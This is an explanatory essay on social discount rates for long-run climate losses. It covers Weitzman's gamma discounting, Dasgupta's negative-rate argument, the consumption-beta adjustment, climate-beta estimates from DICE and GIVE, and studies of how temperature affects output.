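The standard deviation of 1 point is also open to question. If growth has always had the same trend and a volatility of 3%, a century of data gives an estimate of the trend with a standard error of 0.3 points. If we used 0.3 points as the standard deviation, the rate would take more than 1,500 years to reach zero. A standard deviation of 1 point therefore makes sense only if we have some doubt that the past is a good guide to the future.

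Weitzman (2009), in *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting*, considers such doubt justified, at least for the return on capital. He argues that no deep principle lets us project past returns into the distant future, and notes that the industrial revolution began only about two centuries ago.

### Weitzman's declining rates

Weitzman had derived declining rates earlier and more simply, from uncertainty about the discount rate itself. His 2007 review gives equal chances to Stern's rate of 1.4% and a more conventional 6%. He averages the discount factors rather than the rates, which average 3.7%. A dollar 100 years away is worth 24.7 cents today at 1.4% and 0.25 cents at 6%. The average is 12.5 cents, equivalent to a rate of about 2%. At longer horizons the 6% case contributes almost nothing, and the combined rate keeps falling towards 1.4%.

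Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma discounting*, applied this idea to a survey of 2,160 economists. He asked each for a single real discount rate for long-lived environmental projects, and the answers averaged 4% with a standard deviation of 3%. He fitted a gamma distribution to the answers and derived a schedule of discount rates that starts at 4% for the first five years, falls to 1% for years 76 to 300, and is zero after that.

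Weitzman's method could not have produced a negative rate from these answers, because he fitted a gamma distribution, which has no values below zero. According to Dasgupta, 46 economists answered zero and three gave negative numbers, and Weitzman left out all 49 when he fitted the distribution. Including the three negative answers would have made little difference. If each had been −1%, the combined rate would have turned negative only after about 650 years.

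Weitzman also gave no basic reason for averaging discount factors. Greaves explains that Gollier got the opposite result in 2004 by averaging future values instead of present ones. If the interest rate is equally likely to be 1.4% or 6%, a dollar invested today grows to an average of $204 in 100 years. A project that costs a dollar must return at least as much, so the required rate is 5.3%, and it rises towards 6% as the horizon lengthens. Weitzman's method gives 2% under the same assumptions.

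Gollier and Weitzman later agreed on how to resolve the puzzle. Neither method accounts for how much good a dollar does in each possible future. Once the evaluator accounts for this, it no longer matters which date the calculation starts from. Gollier and Hammitt report that the resulting rate declines with the horizon, and that Weitzman's original rule is exactly right if η = 1. But *Gamma discounters are short-termist* (Gollier 2016) shows that no set of social preferences in the standard framework supports the rule in general.

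Weitzman's 2009 paper builds this correction into a model of saving. The return on capital has a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 3%, and its true value stays fixed once society learns it. With δ = 0 and η = 3, the rate for a benefit 100 years away is 0.9%. The chance of a return below 1% is only about one in 200, but low returns would force people to cut consumption sharply, so those futures get a great deal of weight. With η at 4 or more, the rate is zero at every horizon.

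Even so, the rate never becomes negative in that model, because capital always earns a positive return. Whatever the true return is, society can save a unit of wealth and be sure of having at least one unit later. In Dasgupta's model, a year's return can be negative and society has no safe way to carry wealth forward, so a sure unit in the future can be worth more than a unit today.

Dasgupta did not answer Weitzman's survey. He couldn't see why his estimate for 300 years or more had to be a single constant rate, since that would mean forecasting that consumption changes at a constant rate throughout. Weitzman's 2007 argument treats growth as uncertain but constant along each possible path. The Ramsey rule then gives a constant rate on each path, and averaging the discount factors makes the combined rate fall towards the lowest of these rates at longer horizons. Dasgupta again sees no reason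 to consider only constant-growth paths. In his own model the return changes every year and the risk-free rate is the same at every horizon, so he concludes that uncertainty about consumption does not by itself make the rate decline.

He is right that Weitzman's result depends on this assumption, but his own result depends on the opposite one, that growth in one year is independent of growth in the next. Gollier and Hammitt find that unrealistic too, because major inventions, political instability and the exhaustion of natural resources can affect growth for decades. They conclude that the discount rate declines with time if growth shocks persist, so that low growth now makes low growth later more likely. Even if growth isn't constant, the variance of total log growth then increases more than proportionally with time, and the precautionary term becomes larger for more distant losses.

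Moderate persistence isn't enough to make the rate negative, however. Suppose a fixed fraction φ of each year's departure from average growth carries over to the next year. According to van der Ploeg, the precautionary term for very distant losses is then 1/(1−φ)² times as large as it would be without persistence. If half carries over and the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 3%, the term rises from 0.18 to 0.72 percentage points, and the rate is still about 2.3%. The rate becomes negative only if φ is above three-quarters. Van der Ploeg adds that models of this kind, when fitted to data, imply only modest declines in the rate.

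An unknown growth trend is the most persistent kind of shock, since it affects every year equally. Dasgupta accepts the premise of this argument later in the same paper, where he says that the mean and volatility of returns are unknown. If the mean is unknown, a run of bad years is a reason to expect more of them, so his constant discount rate no longer follows.

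## Allowing for losses that arrive when growth is low

The rates worked out so far apply to a loss whose size the evaluator knows in advance. The size of most real losses depends on how the future turns out. A flood does more harm in a country that can't afford sea walls, while an airport closure costs more in a richer world where more people fly. A loss that tends to be larger in poorer futures should be discounted at a lower rate than a loss of known size, and one that tends to be larger in richer futures at a higher rate.

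Suppose consumption is 100 today. In 100 years it will be 400 with probability 0.9, or 50 with probability 0.1. With δ = 0 and η = 2, an extra unit of consumption then does a sixteenth as much good as it does today if consumption is 400, and four times as much if it is 50. The three losses below all have an expected size of 1 unit.

| Loss in 100 years | Size if people are rich | Size if people are poor | Value today | Discount rate |
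|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure loss | 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.8% |
| Only if people are poor | 0 | 10 | 4.00 | −1.4% |
| Only if people are rich | 1.11 | 0 | 0.06 | 2.8% |

Expected consumption in a century is 365, which means growth of 1.3% a year. An analyst who put that growth rate into the Ramsey rule would discount all three losses at 2.6% and undervalue the loss in the poor future by a factor of more than 50.

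A loss that can happen in only one of the two futures is discounted at the Ramsey rate for that future. In the poor future, consumption shrinks by 0.7% a year, so the rate is −1.4%. The probability of the poor future doesn't affect this rate. If the chance were one in 1,000 instead of one in ten, the 10-unit loss would have an expected size of 0.01 and a value today of 0.04, still four times its expected size. A very unlikely loss can therefore have a small value today even at a negative rate, because its low probability reduces its expected size.

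Most losses would occur to some extent in both futures. In this example, the discount rate is zero if the loss is about 2.8 times as large in the poor future as in the rich one, and negative if the ratio is higher.

In Gollier's example with a one-in-ten chance of permanent decline, the discount rate is −1.40% for a benefit that comes mostly in the bad future and 2.49% for one that comes mostly in the good future. Both benefits have an expected size of $1,000 in 100 years, but the first is worth $4,068 today and the second $83.

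Cherbonnier, Gollier and Pommeret (2022), in *Stress discounting*, choose a similar pair of futures to reproduce returns on financial markets, so the assumption that people could end up half as rich may not be too gloomy. With η = 4, they need only a 2.33% chance of a crash, rather than one in ten. A century after the crash, people have half of today's consumption, compared with about four times as much if there is no crash. A loss that occurs only in the crash future has a discount rate of about −2.7% a year at that horizon.

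Published discount rates for a single future are not always comparable. Millner and Heal define a rate for each date and each state of the world, but they value a unit that arrives only in that state, so the rate already includes the state's probability. By their definition, the rate for the poor future in the table would be +0.9%. Multiplying a loss discounted at that rate by the probability would count the probability twice.

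### The general rule

To value a small loss L at date t, the evaluator works out the harm it does in each possible future and averages over them. In any one future the harm is marginal utility times the size of the loss. Dividing by marginal utility today turns this into units of today's consumption:

value today = e^(−δt) × E[(C_t/C₀)^(−η) × L].

Write M for e^(−δt) × (C_t/C₀)^(−η), which is what one unit in a given future is worth today. M is large in poor futures and small in rich ones. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

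value today = E[M] × E[L] + cov(M, L).

The first part is the expected loss discounted at the risk-free rate. The covariance measures how much the loss and M move together. In the two-state example, the first part is 0.46 for all three losses. The covariance adds 3.54 for the loss in the poor future and subtracts 0.39 for the loss in the rich future.

If the size of the loss is unrelated to how rich people are, the covariance is zero and the risk-free rate applies to the expected loss, however uncertain the loss is. Although people normally dislike uncertainty, it doesn't matter here because the losses are marginal. For someone with 100 units, a coin toss between losing nothing and losing 2 is as bad as a sure loss of 1.01, so the uncertainty adds only 0.01 to the expected loss of 1. A toss between losing nothing and losing 20 is as bad as a sure loss of 11.1, so the uncertainty adds 1.1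 to the expected loss of 10. Making the gamble ten times larger makes the effect of the uncertainty about a hundred times larger, and for very small gambles the effect is negligible.

A formula for the discount rate depends on how the loss varies with consumption. The usual assumption is that the loss L is proportional to C_t^β, apart from random variation unrelated to consumption. The exponent β is the consumption beta, the percentage change in the loss when consumption is 1% higher. If β = 1, the loss is a fixed share of consumption, and if β = −1, halving consumption doubles the loss.

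Assume again that total log growth follows a bell curve with mean μt, and write v for its variance divided by t. By the rule for bell curves, the average of M × L is proportional to

e^(−δt + (β−η)μt + ½(β−η)²vt),

and the average of L alone is proportional to

e^(βμt + ½β²vt).

The discount factor is the first divided by the second. Expanding the squares and cancelling leaves

r = δ + ημ + (ηβ − ½η²)v.

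When β = 0, this is the risk-free rate from the previous section. Each unit of β adds ηv to the rate. Gollier writes the rule as finance textbooks do, with a risk-free rate plus β times a risk premium.

Uncertainty about growth lowers the rate only if β is below η/2. This uncertainty raises the average of M × L by a factor that depends on (β−η)², and the expected loss by a factor that depends on β². The rate falls when the first factor is larger, which happens when β is closer to zero than to η.

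With η = 2 the threshold is β = 1, so uncertainty lowers the rate on any loss that grows less than in proportion to consumption, even if the loss is larger in richer futures. For a loss that is a fixed share of consumption, the effects cancel and the rate is the same as if growth were certain. With Stern's η of 1 the threshold is one half, and uncertainty raises the rate on a proportional loss.

These thresholds apply when the futures being compared have the same average log growth. If they instead have the same expected percentage growth rate g, the threshold is (η+1)/2, or 1.5 when η = 2.

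### How strong the link has to be

The previous section used average growth of 1.5% a year, yearly volatility of 3%, and a trend that could differ from the best guess with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. With δ = 0 and η = 2, the rate for a loss t years away is then

3% + (2β − 2) × (0.09% + 0.01% × t).

| β | Rate for a loss 100 years away | Value today of an expected $1 | Average rate turns negative after |
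|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −3.5% | $34 | 41 years |
| −1 | −1.4% | $3.90 | 66 years |
| 0 | 0.8% | $0.44 | 141 years |
| 0.5 | 1.9% | $0.15 | 291 years |
| 1 | 3.0% | $0.05 | never |
| 2 | 5.2% | $0.006 | never |

At 50 years, the discount rate is negative only if β is below −1.5. At 100 years, a β of −0.4 is low enough, and at 200 years, any β below about 0.3 is low enough.

A negative β also makes the result depend less on extreme futures. For a sure loss, the zero rate at 141 years comes mostly from futures that shrink by about 1.3% a year, and the chance of a trend that bad is one in 400. With β = −1, the zero rate at 66 years comes mostly from futures that shrink by about 0.5% a year and leave people with three-quarters of what we have, and the chance of a trend that bad is about one in 40.

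Almost all of this comes from the uncertain trend. If the evaluator knew the trend and faced only the yearly shocks, v would be 0.09% at every horizon, and β would have to be below about −15.7 for the rate to be negative. At that value, a 10% drop in consumption would make the loss five times as large. Correlation with growth therefore has little effect by itself when growth follows a bell curve with the volatility recorded in western countries.

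The risk of a disaster can make the discount rate negative for losses that arrive when growth is low. Gollier considers a case with log growth of 2% in normal years, volatility of 3%, and a 1% chance each year that consumption halves for good. With η = 2, the rate for a sure loss is 0.7%. His equation gives 2.5% for a loss with β = 1 and −2.5% for one with β = −1, at every horizon. (He reports 2.45% as the premium for β = 1, but his equation gives that as the whole rate, of which the premium is about 1.7 points.) The rate is negative for any β below about −0.3, even with no uncertainty about the long-run trend.

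The straight-line formula for the discount rate, which assumes bell-curve growth, is unreliable when consumption can crash. Cherbonnier and colleagues give the example of a project that matures in one year and pays 2 units normally and 4 in a crash, so its β is −1.96. In their model, a crash has a 2.33% chance and cuts consumption to 72% of its present level. The formula gives the project a discount rate of −2.92%, but the exact rate is −5.25%. Over one year this hardly matters, since the present values are 2.11 and 2.16, but the same gap in rates over a century would change the present value by a factor of about ten.

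The formula can even get the sign wrong. In the two-state example at the start of this section, a loss with β = −1 is eight times as large in the poor future as in the rich one, and its exact rate is −0.65%. With the example's mean and variance of log consumption, the formula gives +0.8%, because its bell curve gives too little weight to a one-in-ten chance of ending up half as rich. Where a few distinct futures matter most, valuing the loss in each future separately and then averaging works better, and Cherbonnier and colleagues recommend this method to governments.

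A fixed β is also a strong assumption over such a wide range. With β = −1, a loss that takes 1% of consumption at today's level would take all of it if people consumed a tenth as much as we do. A loss that large isn't marginal, so the formula no longer applies.

Negative betas are unusual. Gollier says that most projects yield more when the economy does well, and names military defence, intensive care units and earthquake-resistant building as exceptions. Using American data for 1997–2018, he reports β estimates of 2.27 for rail transport and −0.32 for hospitals. From experts' forecasts of growth up to 2100, he gets a risk-free rate of 2.4% for a benefit 90 years away and a premium of 1.8 percentage points for each unit of β, which gives rates of about 6.5% for railways and 1.8% for hospitals. On those figures, the rate is negative only if β is below −1.3. But the analyst needs to know how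 a loss will vary with consumption over centuries, and two decades of sector data are weak evidence of that. For climate damage, Dietz et al. (2017) use models to estimate a β close to +1 for about the first hundred years.

### What Dasgupta's proof covers

Dasgupta's equations under uncertainty give a separate discount rate for every possible path of consumption, so the rate is low or negative on the paths where people end up poor. These rates already give M. The correlated case requires one more step, which is to multiply M by a loss that differs from path to path before averaging.

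He doesn't take that step, because his risk-free rate applies only to "sure changes" to consumption. He also says his model leaves out climate change, because even the simplest model that includes it is far more complicated than his purpose requires. His model therefore can't show climate losses being larger or smaller in poor futures. His remark that warming will hurt people in the tropics who are already poor is about who bears the loss, and he makes it about the case where the forecast is certain.

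One correlated payoff is present in his model all the same, namely the return on capital. Consumption rises and falls in proportion to that return, so capital has a β of 1. Its expected return exceeds the risk-free rate by ησ², which is exactly the premium the β formula gives. Extending the result to other losses takes one line:

r = ln(1 + r̄) + (β − 1)ησ².

With Dasgupta's expected return of 4% and η = 3, the discount rate for a loss with β = −1 is negative once volatility exceeds about 8%, while the threshold for a sure loss is 11.4%. At the recorded volatility of 3%, the rate for the loss with β = −1 is still 3.4%.

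The covariance step comes from work on asset prices and public investment in the 1970s. In 1970 Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that a government may ignore a project's risk because it can spread that risk over so many taxpayers. Gollier (2025), in *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta*, points out that this holds only for projects whose returns are unrelated to national income. Arrow and Lind had stated this condition, and Agnar Sandmo took it up in 1972. According to Ahsan and Tsigaris, in *Measuring the Social Discount Rate under Uncertainty*, Sandmo wanted the public and private sectors to use the same discount rate. Mark Rubinstein, Robert Lucas and Douglas Breeden then developed the consumption-based theory of asset prices between 1976 and 1979. Dasgupta knew this theory, and cites a finance textbook for his risk-free formula.

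In *Climate Policies Deserve a Negative Discount Rate*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013) extend results by Weitzman and Gollier. They argue that a negative rate may be justified for the long-run effects of climate policy because growth is uncertain and because cutting emissions brings larger benefits in bad climate scenarios.

Dasgupta can fairly be credited with the principle that a unit counts for more in a future where people are poorer, and with the proof that this can make the rate negative for a sure loss. It isn't fair to cite him for the claim that a loss concentrated in poor futures gets a lower rate than a sure one, still less for the claim that any actual loss is concentrated there. The difference matters because adjusting for a loss's risk can either raise or lower the rate. Gollier lists Dasgupta's paper among those that applied the Ramsey rule to climate damage without this adjustment,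 and criticizes them because it would have raised the rate. If β is 1 and η is 2, the adjustment cancels the entire reduction in the rate due to uncertainty about growth.

### Common mistakes

A loss that is larger when people are poor should be discounted at a lower rate, but it is easy to get the sign of β backwards. Companies demand a higher return from an investment that does badly in a recession, and an analyst may by habit apply a higher rate to a loss that is worst in hard times. That would make future losses count least when they hit people at their poorest. The higher rate is right for benefits that shrink in hard times, because they are worth less if they fail to arrive when people need them. The safest course is to treat the loss that a policy prevents as the policy's benefit, and to use a negative β if that benefit is larger when people are poor. With the parameters in the last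 table, using β = 1 instead of the correct β = −1 cuts the value of an expected $1 loss in 100 years from $3.90 to 5 cents.

A second mistake is to adjust for risk twice. An analyst can correctly value a loss that varies with consumption either by discounting the expected loss at a rate that includes β, or by replacing the uncertain loss with its certainty equivalent (the sure loss at the same date that would be equally bad) and discounting that at the risk-free rate. In the two-state example, the 10-unit loss in the poor future has a certainty equivalent of 8.8 units. Discounting 8.8 at 0.8% a year gives 4 units today, and so does discounting the expected loss of 1 at −1.4%. Discounting the 8.8 at −1.4% adjusts for risk twice and gives 35.

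Gollier quotes American guidance from 2023 as setting a discount rate of 2.0% for benefits and costs that analysts have already converted to certainty equivalents, and 3.1% for those they haven't. He warns elsewhere that evaluators who leave rare disasters out of their forecasts will get certainty equivalents almost equal to the expected values, and so will in effect have made no adjustment for risk.

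The β formula requires losses to accompany low growth, but they need not cause it. For example, a long war might slow growth and also leave dams unrepaired. Dam failures would then be worse in poorer futures, even though they had not made those futures poor. An analyst who insisted on proof that dam failures caused the slowdown would wrongly reject the adjustment.

If the loss is the reason people are poor, on the other hand, the formula gives the wrong answer, because it values each unit as if people would have been poor anyway. If the loss to be prevented in the two-state example is the fall from 400 to 50 itself, the expected loss is a tenth of 350 units, or 35. At −1.4% a year, this would be worth 140 units today. Comparing utility at 400 with utility at 50 gives only 17.5, equivalent to a discount rate of +0.7%, because a rich society would hardly miss the first units lost. Warming as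 a whole might be what makes people poor, but one extra ton of carbon dioxide adds only a little to the damage, so its discount rate can properly be negative if that addition is larger in the poorer futures.

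## Estimating whether climate losses are worse in poorer futures

Whether an extra ton of carbon dioxide does more harm in poorer futures depends on what makes those futures poor. If productivity grows slowly, people earn less, burn less fuel and own less that a storm can destroy. The extra ton then does less harm than it would in a rich future, and β is positive. But people could also be poor because the climate is unusually sensitive to carbon dioxide, or because each degree of warming costs more than expected. In those futures the extra ton does more harm than usual, and β is negative.

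The β close to +1 that Gollier quotes comes from *The climate beta* by Dietz, Gollier and Kessler (2018). They derive a β for each kind of uncertainty, then use simulations to see which kind matters more.

### The two effects in a simple model

In their simple model, emissions are proportional to output, and warming is proportional to total emissions. Warming destroys a share D of output, and D rises with the kth power of warming. If k = 2, as in DICE, doubling the warming quadruples D.

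The benefit of emitting one ton less is then proportional to Y^k, where Y is output before damage. One factor of Y is there because a richer economy has more to lose from each degree. The other k − 1 factors are there because a richer economy emits more, and each ton does more harm in a hotter world. If output is the only uncertain quantity,

β = k(1 − D) / (1 − (k + 1)D).

This is close to k when damage is small. With k = 2 and damage of 5% of output, it is 2.24. If richer economies don't lose more from each degree, β is only about k − 1. It is then negative only if k is below 1, which would mean that each further degree does less harm than the last, whereas most studies of damage find that it does more.

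If output is certain, and only the warming per ton or the damage per degree is uncertain,

β = −(1 − D) / D,

which is −19 when damage is 5% of output. The number is so large because damage is a small part of the economy. If damage turns out 1% higher, at 5.05% of output, one ton less also saves 1% more, but consumption is only about 0.05% lower.

If uncertainty about growth and uncertainty about damage are independent, the combined β is an average of their separate values, 2.24 and −19, weighted by how much of the variance of log consumption each one causes. With yearly volatility of 3% and a growth trend uncertain by 1 percentage point, log consumption in 100 years has a standard deviation of 1.04. Damage of 5% of output, give or take 5 points, contributes a standard deviation of only 0.05. That is about 0.3% of the variance, so the combined β is 2.19.

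For β to fall to zero, damage would have to be so uncertain that a surprise of one standard deviation reduced people's consumption by about 30%. If the evaluator knew the growth trend, 10% would be enough. Uncertainty about the growth trend is therefore the largest contributor both to the lower discount rate for a sure loss and to the positive β.

### Ten uncertain inputs in DICE

Dietz and colleagues then ran the 2013 version of DICE 50,000 times with ten uncertain inputs. Five concern the economy: the trend of productivity growth, the shocks around that trend, population, the cost of clean technology, and how fast the economy would move away from carbon without any policy. Two concern the climate: how much carbon the oceans and plants absorb, and climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The last three concern damage: two coefficients set how fast it rises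 with temperature, and one sets how strongly it grows with income. The team estimated the productivity figures from British and American records for 1820–2010.

In each run they removed a billion tons of carbon dioxide in 2015, a tiny fraction of the roughly 3,200 billion tons in the air, and recorded how much this raised consumption per head at each later date. For each date, they then regressed the logarithm of this gain on the logarithm of consumption, and the slope is β.

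| Uncertain inputs | 2025 | 2065 | 2115 | 2165 | 2215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity shocks only | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Productivity shocks and climate sensitivity | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| The same, plus the three damage inputs | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| All ten | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

Productivity shocks alone give a β of about 1, and climate sensitivity is the only other input that changes it much by itself. β declines after 2100 under business as usual, when warming is severe enough for climate uncertainty to matter more. In DICE runs with emissions cuts aimed at 2°C, β stayed between 0.9 and 1 throughout.

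These values are about half what the simple model gives for k = 2, probably because an extra ton in DICE warms the planet less when the air already holds more carbon dioxide. This offsets the steeper damage at higher temperatures.

Dietz and colleagues attribute the positive β to temporary shocks rather than to uncertainty about the trend, because β stayed at 1.06 when they added trend uncertainty. But they don't report a run with trend uncertainty alone. If that run also gave a β of about 1, combining the two sources would leave β unchanged, so the table can't separate their effects. Every row also includes productivity shocks, so the table doesn't show what β would be if growth were certain.

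With the parameters from the earlier sections (δ = 0, η = 2 and average growth of 1.5%), a β of 0.85 gives a discount rate of 2.7% for a loss 100 years away. A β of 0.5 gives a rate of 0.9% for a loss 200 years away.

The weakest input is how damage grows with income. Dietz and colleagues assume that damage is on average proportional to income, with some uncertainty, and their evidence is a single study that used another integrated assessment model. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested in 1992 that development may be poor countries' best defence against climate change, since richer people can protect themselves better. In the simple model, β would be about one lower if damage didn't grow with income. DICE's estimate of β would then be near zero, and the discount rate for a loss 100 years away would be near 0.8%.

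### The case for a negative β

Sandsmark and Vennemo made the first explicit estimate of the climate β in 2007. According to Dietz and colleagues, the only uncertain quantity in the 2007 model was how much output a given amount of warming destroys. Large damage therefore always came with low consumption and a large benefit from cutting emissions, so β was negative. Kent Daniel and colleagues also found a negative β in a 2015 asset-pricing model that separates aversion to risk from aversion to inequality over time. Both models treat growth before damage as certain. In 2011, Nordhaus treated productivity as uncertain and found that people were richer on average in the futures with the most warming.

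A negative β from a model with certain growth can't be combined with a discount rate that is already low because growth is uncertain. If growth before damage is certain to be 1.5% a year, and damage in 100 years is 5% of output, give or take 5 points, then β is −19. But consumption varies so little between these futures that the discount rate is still about 2.9%, compared with 3% without uncertainty. The −1.4% that the earlier formula gives for β = −1 depends on an uncertain growth trend, and models like DICE don't give a β of −1 when the trend is that uncertain.

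Weitzman's 2013 argument for a negative β is harder to dismiss. He described cutting emissions as insurance against catastrophic warming, and a regression slope can miss the value of insurance. Suppose consumption is 100 today, and in 100 years it is 800 or 200, with a probability of 49.5% each, or 25 after a climate catastrophe, with a probability of 1%. An extra batch of emissions reduces consumption by 8 units in the richest future, 2 in the middle one and 10 after the catastrophe.

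In this example β, measured as a regression slope, is 0.82, close to what Dietz and colleagues found. With η = 2, however, the loss is worth 1.9 units today, 1.6 of which come from the catastrophe. The exact discount rate is 1.0% a year, but the β formula gives 2.5%, which would undervalue the loss by a factor of nearly five.

Dietz and colleagues included a long upper tail for climate sensitivity, and damage that can rise very steeply with temperature. They also report that the logarithm of the benefit rises linearly with the logarithm of consumption in their runs, so the slope is a fair summary of DICE. These results don't settle the argument with Weitzman, because DICE might make catastrophes too rare. Dietz and Asheim, who supplied one of the damage distributions, found very little chance that consumption would fall from one decade to the next during this century.

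A negative β can also arise without a catastrophe, if the economy grows richer through clean technology. Zhou and van der Ploeg (2024), in *Structural change and the climate risk premium during the green transition*, split the economy into a clean sector and a carbon-intensive one, each with its own productivity shocks. When the clean sector does unexpectedly well, people become richer and buy fewer carbon-intensive goods, so there is less warming and an extra ton of carbon does less harm. Climate losses are therefore smaller in richer futures, provided people can easily switch between the two kinds of goods and the shocks to the two sectors aren't closely linked.

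In the simulations, cutting emissions makes consumption less volatile from about 2050 to 2150. Before then, the clean sector is too small to have this effect. Afterwards it dominates the economy, so there is little left to switch from and β becomes positive again. The effect on the price of carbon is small, peaking around 2100, when uncertainty raises the value of avoiding a ton by a little over 3%, or by a little over 8% if people switch more easily.

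Zhou and van der Ploeg also describe Derek Lemoine's 2021 finding that cutting emissions can work as insurance even when damage is proportional to output, because warming can rise less than in proportion to emissions. A ton then adds more warming in a slow-growing, low-emission future than in a fast-growing one, which lowers β.

### Why a lower rate can go with a smaller present value

A lower β can raise or lower the present value of a loss. It lowers the discount rate, but in a growing economy it also lowers the expected loss, because a loss that rises with consumption will be much larger in 100 years than one that doesn't.

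The table shows both effects for an extra emission that would cost $1 if people were as rich as they are today. It assumes the loss is proportional to consumption raised to the power β and uses the same parameters as the earlier sections.

| β | Discount rate over 100 years | Expected loss in 100 years | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −3.5% | $0.44 | $15.18 |
| −1 | −1.4% | $0.38 | $1.50 |
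| 0 | 0.8% | $1.00 | $0.44 |
| 0.6 | 2.1% | $2.99 | $0.36 |
| 1 | 3.0% | $7.73 | $0.38 |
| 2 | 5.2% | $178 | $1.00 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.6 cuts the discount rate by almost a percentage point but slightly reduces the present value of the loss. As β falls below 0.6, the present value rises, slowly at first and then steeply.

The turning point comes from the formula for the average of M × L in the previous section. When δ = 0, a loss that would be $1 at today's consumption is worth

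e^((β − η)μt + ½(β − η)²vt)

today, where v is the variance of log consumption at date t divided by t. This increases with β only when β is above η − μ/v. At 100 years v is 1.09%, so the threshold is 2 − 1.5/1.09, or about 0.62.

Dietz and colleagues derive the same formula for the threshold but get a very different value. They take growth of 2% and volatility of 4% from historical US data, and treat trend growth as known. With η = 2, the threshold is −10.5, so a higher β raises the value of almost any project, and they conclude that the value of cutting emissions rises with β.

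When the trend is uncertain, v grows with the horizon and so does the threshold, which is about −0.5 at 50 years, 0.6 at 100 and 1.3 at 200. Their conclusion therefore holds for damage in the next few decades. It fails for a loss 200 years away, because lowering β from 1 to 0.5 triples the present value, from $0.40 to $1.22.

*Disentangling the Roles of Growth Uncertainty, Discounting, and the Climate Beta* (Prest, 2023) allows for lasting uncertainty about growth and still finds that a lower β usually reduces the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the harm from one extra ton. The difference probably comes from η. *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon* (Newell, Pizer and Prest, 2022) fits η to market interest rates and gets 1.25 when the near-term rate is 2%. With that value, the threshold for β at 100 years is about −0.1, and most climate models have a higher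 β.

Prest also shows that uncertainty about growth raises the social cost of carbon unless β equals η, when it has no effect, because the formula depends on uncertainty only through the square of β − η. He warns that analysts often take damage from a single forecast and then discount it at a rate that includes a risk premium. With β = 1 in the example above, the loss on the central growth path is $4.48, worth 22 cents today at 3%. The expected loss over all the paths is $7.73, worth 38 cents. Using only the central path therefore understates the value by about two-fifths.

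### Using a separate rate for each future

An evaluator can avoid estimating β by simulating many futures and discounting each one at its own rate. Newell and colleagues propose this method for official estimates, using the Ramsey rule to set the rate in each future. The average across futures then reflects any link between growth and damage.

They tried the rule in DICE with 10,000 simulated growth paths. The US government's estimate from DICE was $42 for a ton emitted in 2015, in 2020 dollars and at a constant 3% discount rate. Fixing the emissions path and updating population and average growth raised it to $56. When they made growth uncertain but kept the 3% rate, the average rose to $136, because a few futures with very fast growth had enormous damage. Discounting each future at its own rate (with δ = 0.8% and η = 1.53) lowered the average to $78.

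They also calculated that if an analyst ignores the link and discounts expected damage at the risk-free rate, as if β were zero, the cost of a ton comes to thousands of dollars. An analyst who applies the low or negative rate for a sure loss to damage from a model like DICE makes this mistake.

Newell and colleagues kept emissions the same in every future, so damage rises with growth in this test only because of DICE's assumption that damage is a share of output. They take no position on the true β, and say the rule would work equally well with a negative β if the growth rates include climate damage.

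The cost of a ton is sensitive to η once η gets close to 2. If the near-term rate stays at 3%, the cost is between $65 and $78 for any η from 0.35 to 1.53, but over $100 for any η above 1.85. With η = 2, the risk-free rate is negative in every year after 2260. Even so, the cost stays finite in the calibrated version, because the futures with the lowest rates are also those with the least to lose.

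Prest finds that in GIVE, a newer integrated assessment model that also simulates uncertain growth and damage together, the discount rate for climate damage is above the risk-free rate. The gap widens over time, reaching 2.7 percentage points by 2300. Barrage and Nordhaus, in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, use a simpler method in the 2023 version of DICE. According to Prest, they assume a β of 0.6 and multiply it by a 6% risk premium from financial markets, which adds 3.6 points to the rate at every horizon. In both models, therefore, climate damage is larger in richer futures.

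### Whether warming lowers output or its growth

All these estimates of β depend on how much warming can reduce people's incomes. Most integrated assessment models assume that a given temperature reduces output by a given share and that growth otherwise continues as before. If a hotter climate instead slowed growth every year, the losses would accumulate and climate uncertainty would account for more of the difference between rich and poor futures, which would lower β.

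In some asset-pricing models, such as those by Ravi Bansal and colleagues, warming raises the risk of disasters that permanently reduce growth, and investors demand compensation for that risk. A ton of carbon dioxide then causes much of its harm by making bad futures more likely, so cutting emissions has insurance value. The size of that value depends on whether warming permanently lowers growth.

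*Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues, 2026) compares eight studies that use past data to estimate the effect of temperature on output. The studies used different climate scenarios, temperature records and starting years, so Kopits and colleagues put the results into the GIVE model with the same projections of growth, emissions and warming. They discount using the rule of Newell and colleagues.

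| Study | Effect of a temporary rise in temperature on output | US output lost in 2100 | Cost to the US of a ton emitted in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and others (2021) | lasts for some years | 0.4% | $10 |
| Newell and others (2021) | disappears | 0.5% | $10 |
| Casey and others (2023) | lasts for some years | 0.6% | $14 |
| Harding and others (2025) | lasts for some years | 1.8% | $38 |
| Nath and others (2025) | lasts for some years | 3.4% | $65 |
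| Burke and others (2015) | permanent | 16.5% | $1,000 |

(The other two studies, which also find temporary effects, give losses of 0.5% and 3.4%.)

The last row is so different because a permanent effect adds up over time, while even a fairly small amount of fading removes most of the damage. Suppose one extra degree lowers output by 1% in the year it occurs. If none of that loss fades, a lasting extra degree lowers output by about another 1% each year, or by roughly half after 75 years. In the study by Harding and colleagues, 85% of the loss carries over from one year to the next, so the total levels off at about 6.7%, since 1/(1 − 0.85) is about 6.7.

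Kopits and colleagues judge that the newer studies, which use more flexible methods, show effects that last for years but not forever. Ishan Nath and colleagues give a theoretical reason to doubt permanent effects. They argue that technology spreading across borders ties countries' growth rates together, so one country can't keep falling further behind merely because it is hot. But data on past weather can't show the effects of changes that haven't happened yet, such as a large rise in sea level, and these studies leave out deaths and other losses that don't appear in GDP.

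Even the permanent effect wouldn't make Americans poorer than they are today, because growth of 1.5% a year until 2100 would far outweigh a loss of 16.5%. The discount rate for a sure loss in 2100 would still be positive, unless growth was also very uncertain.

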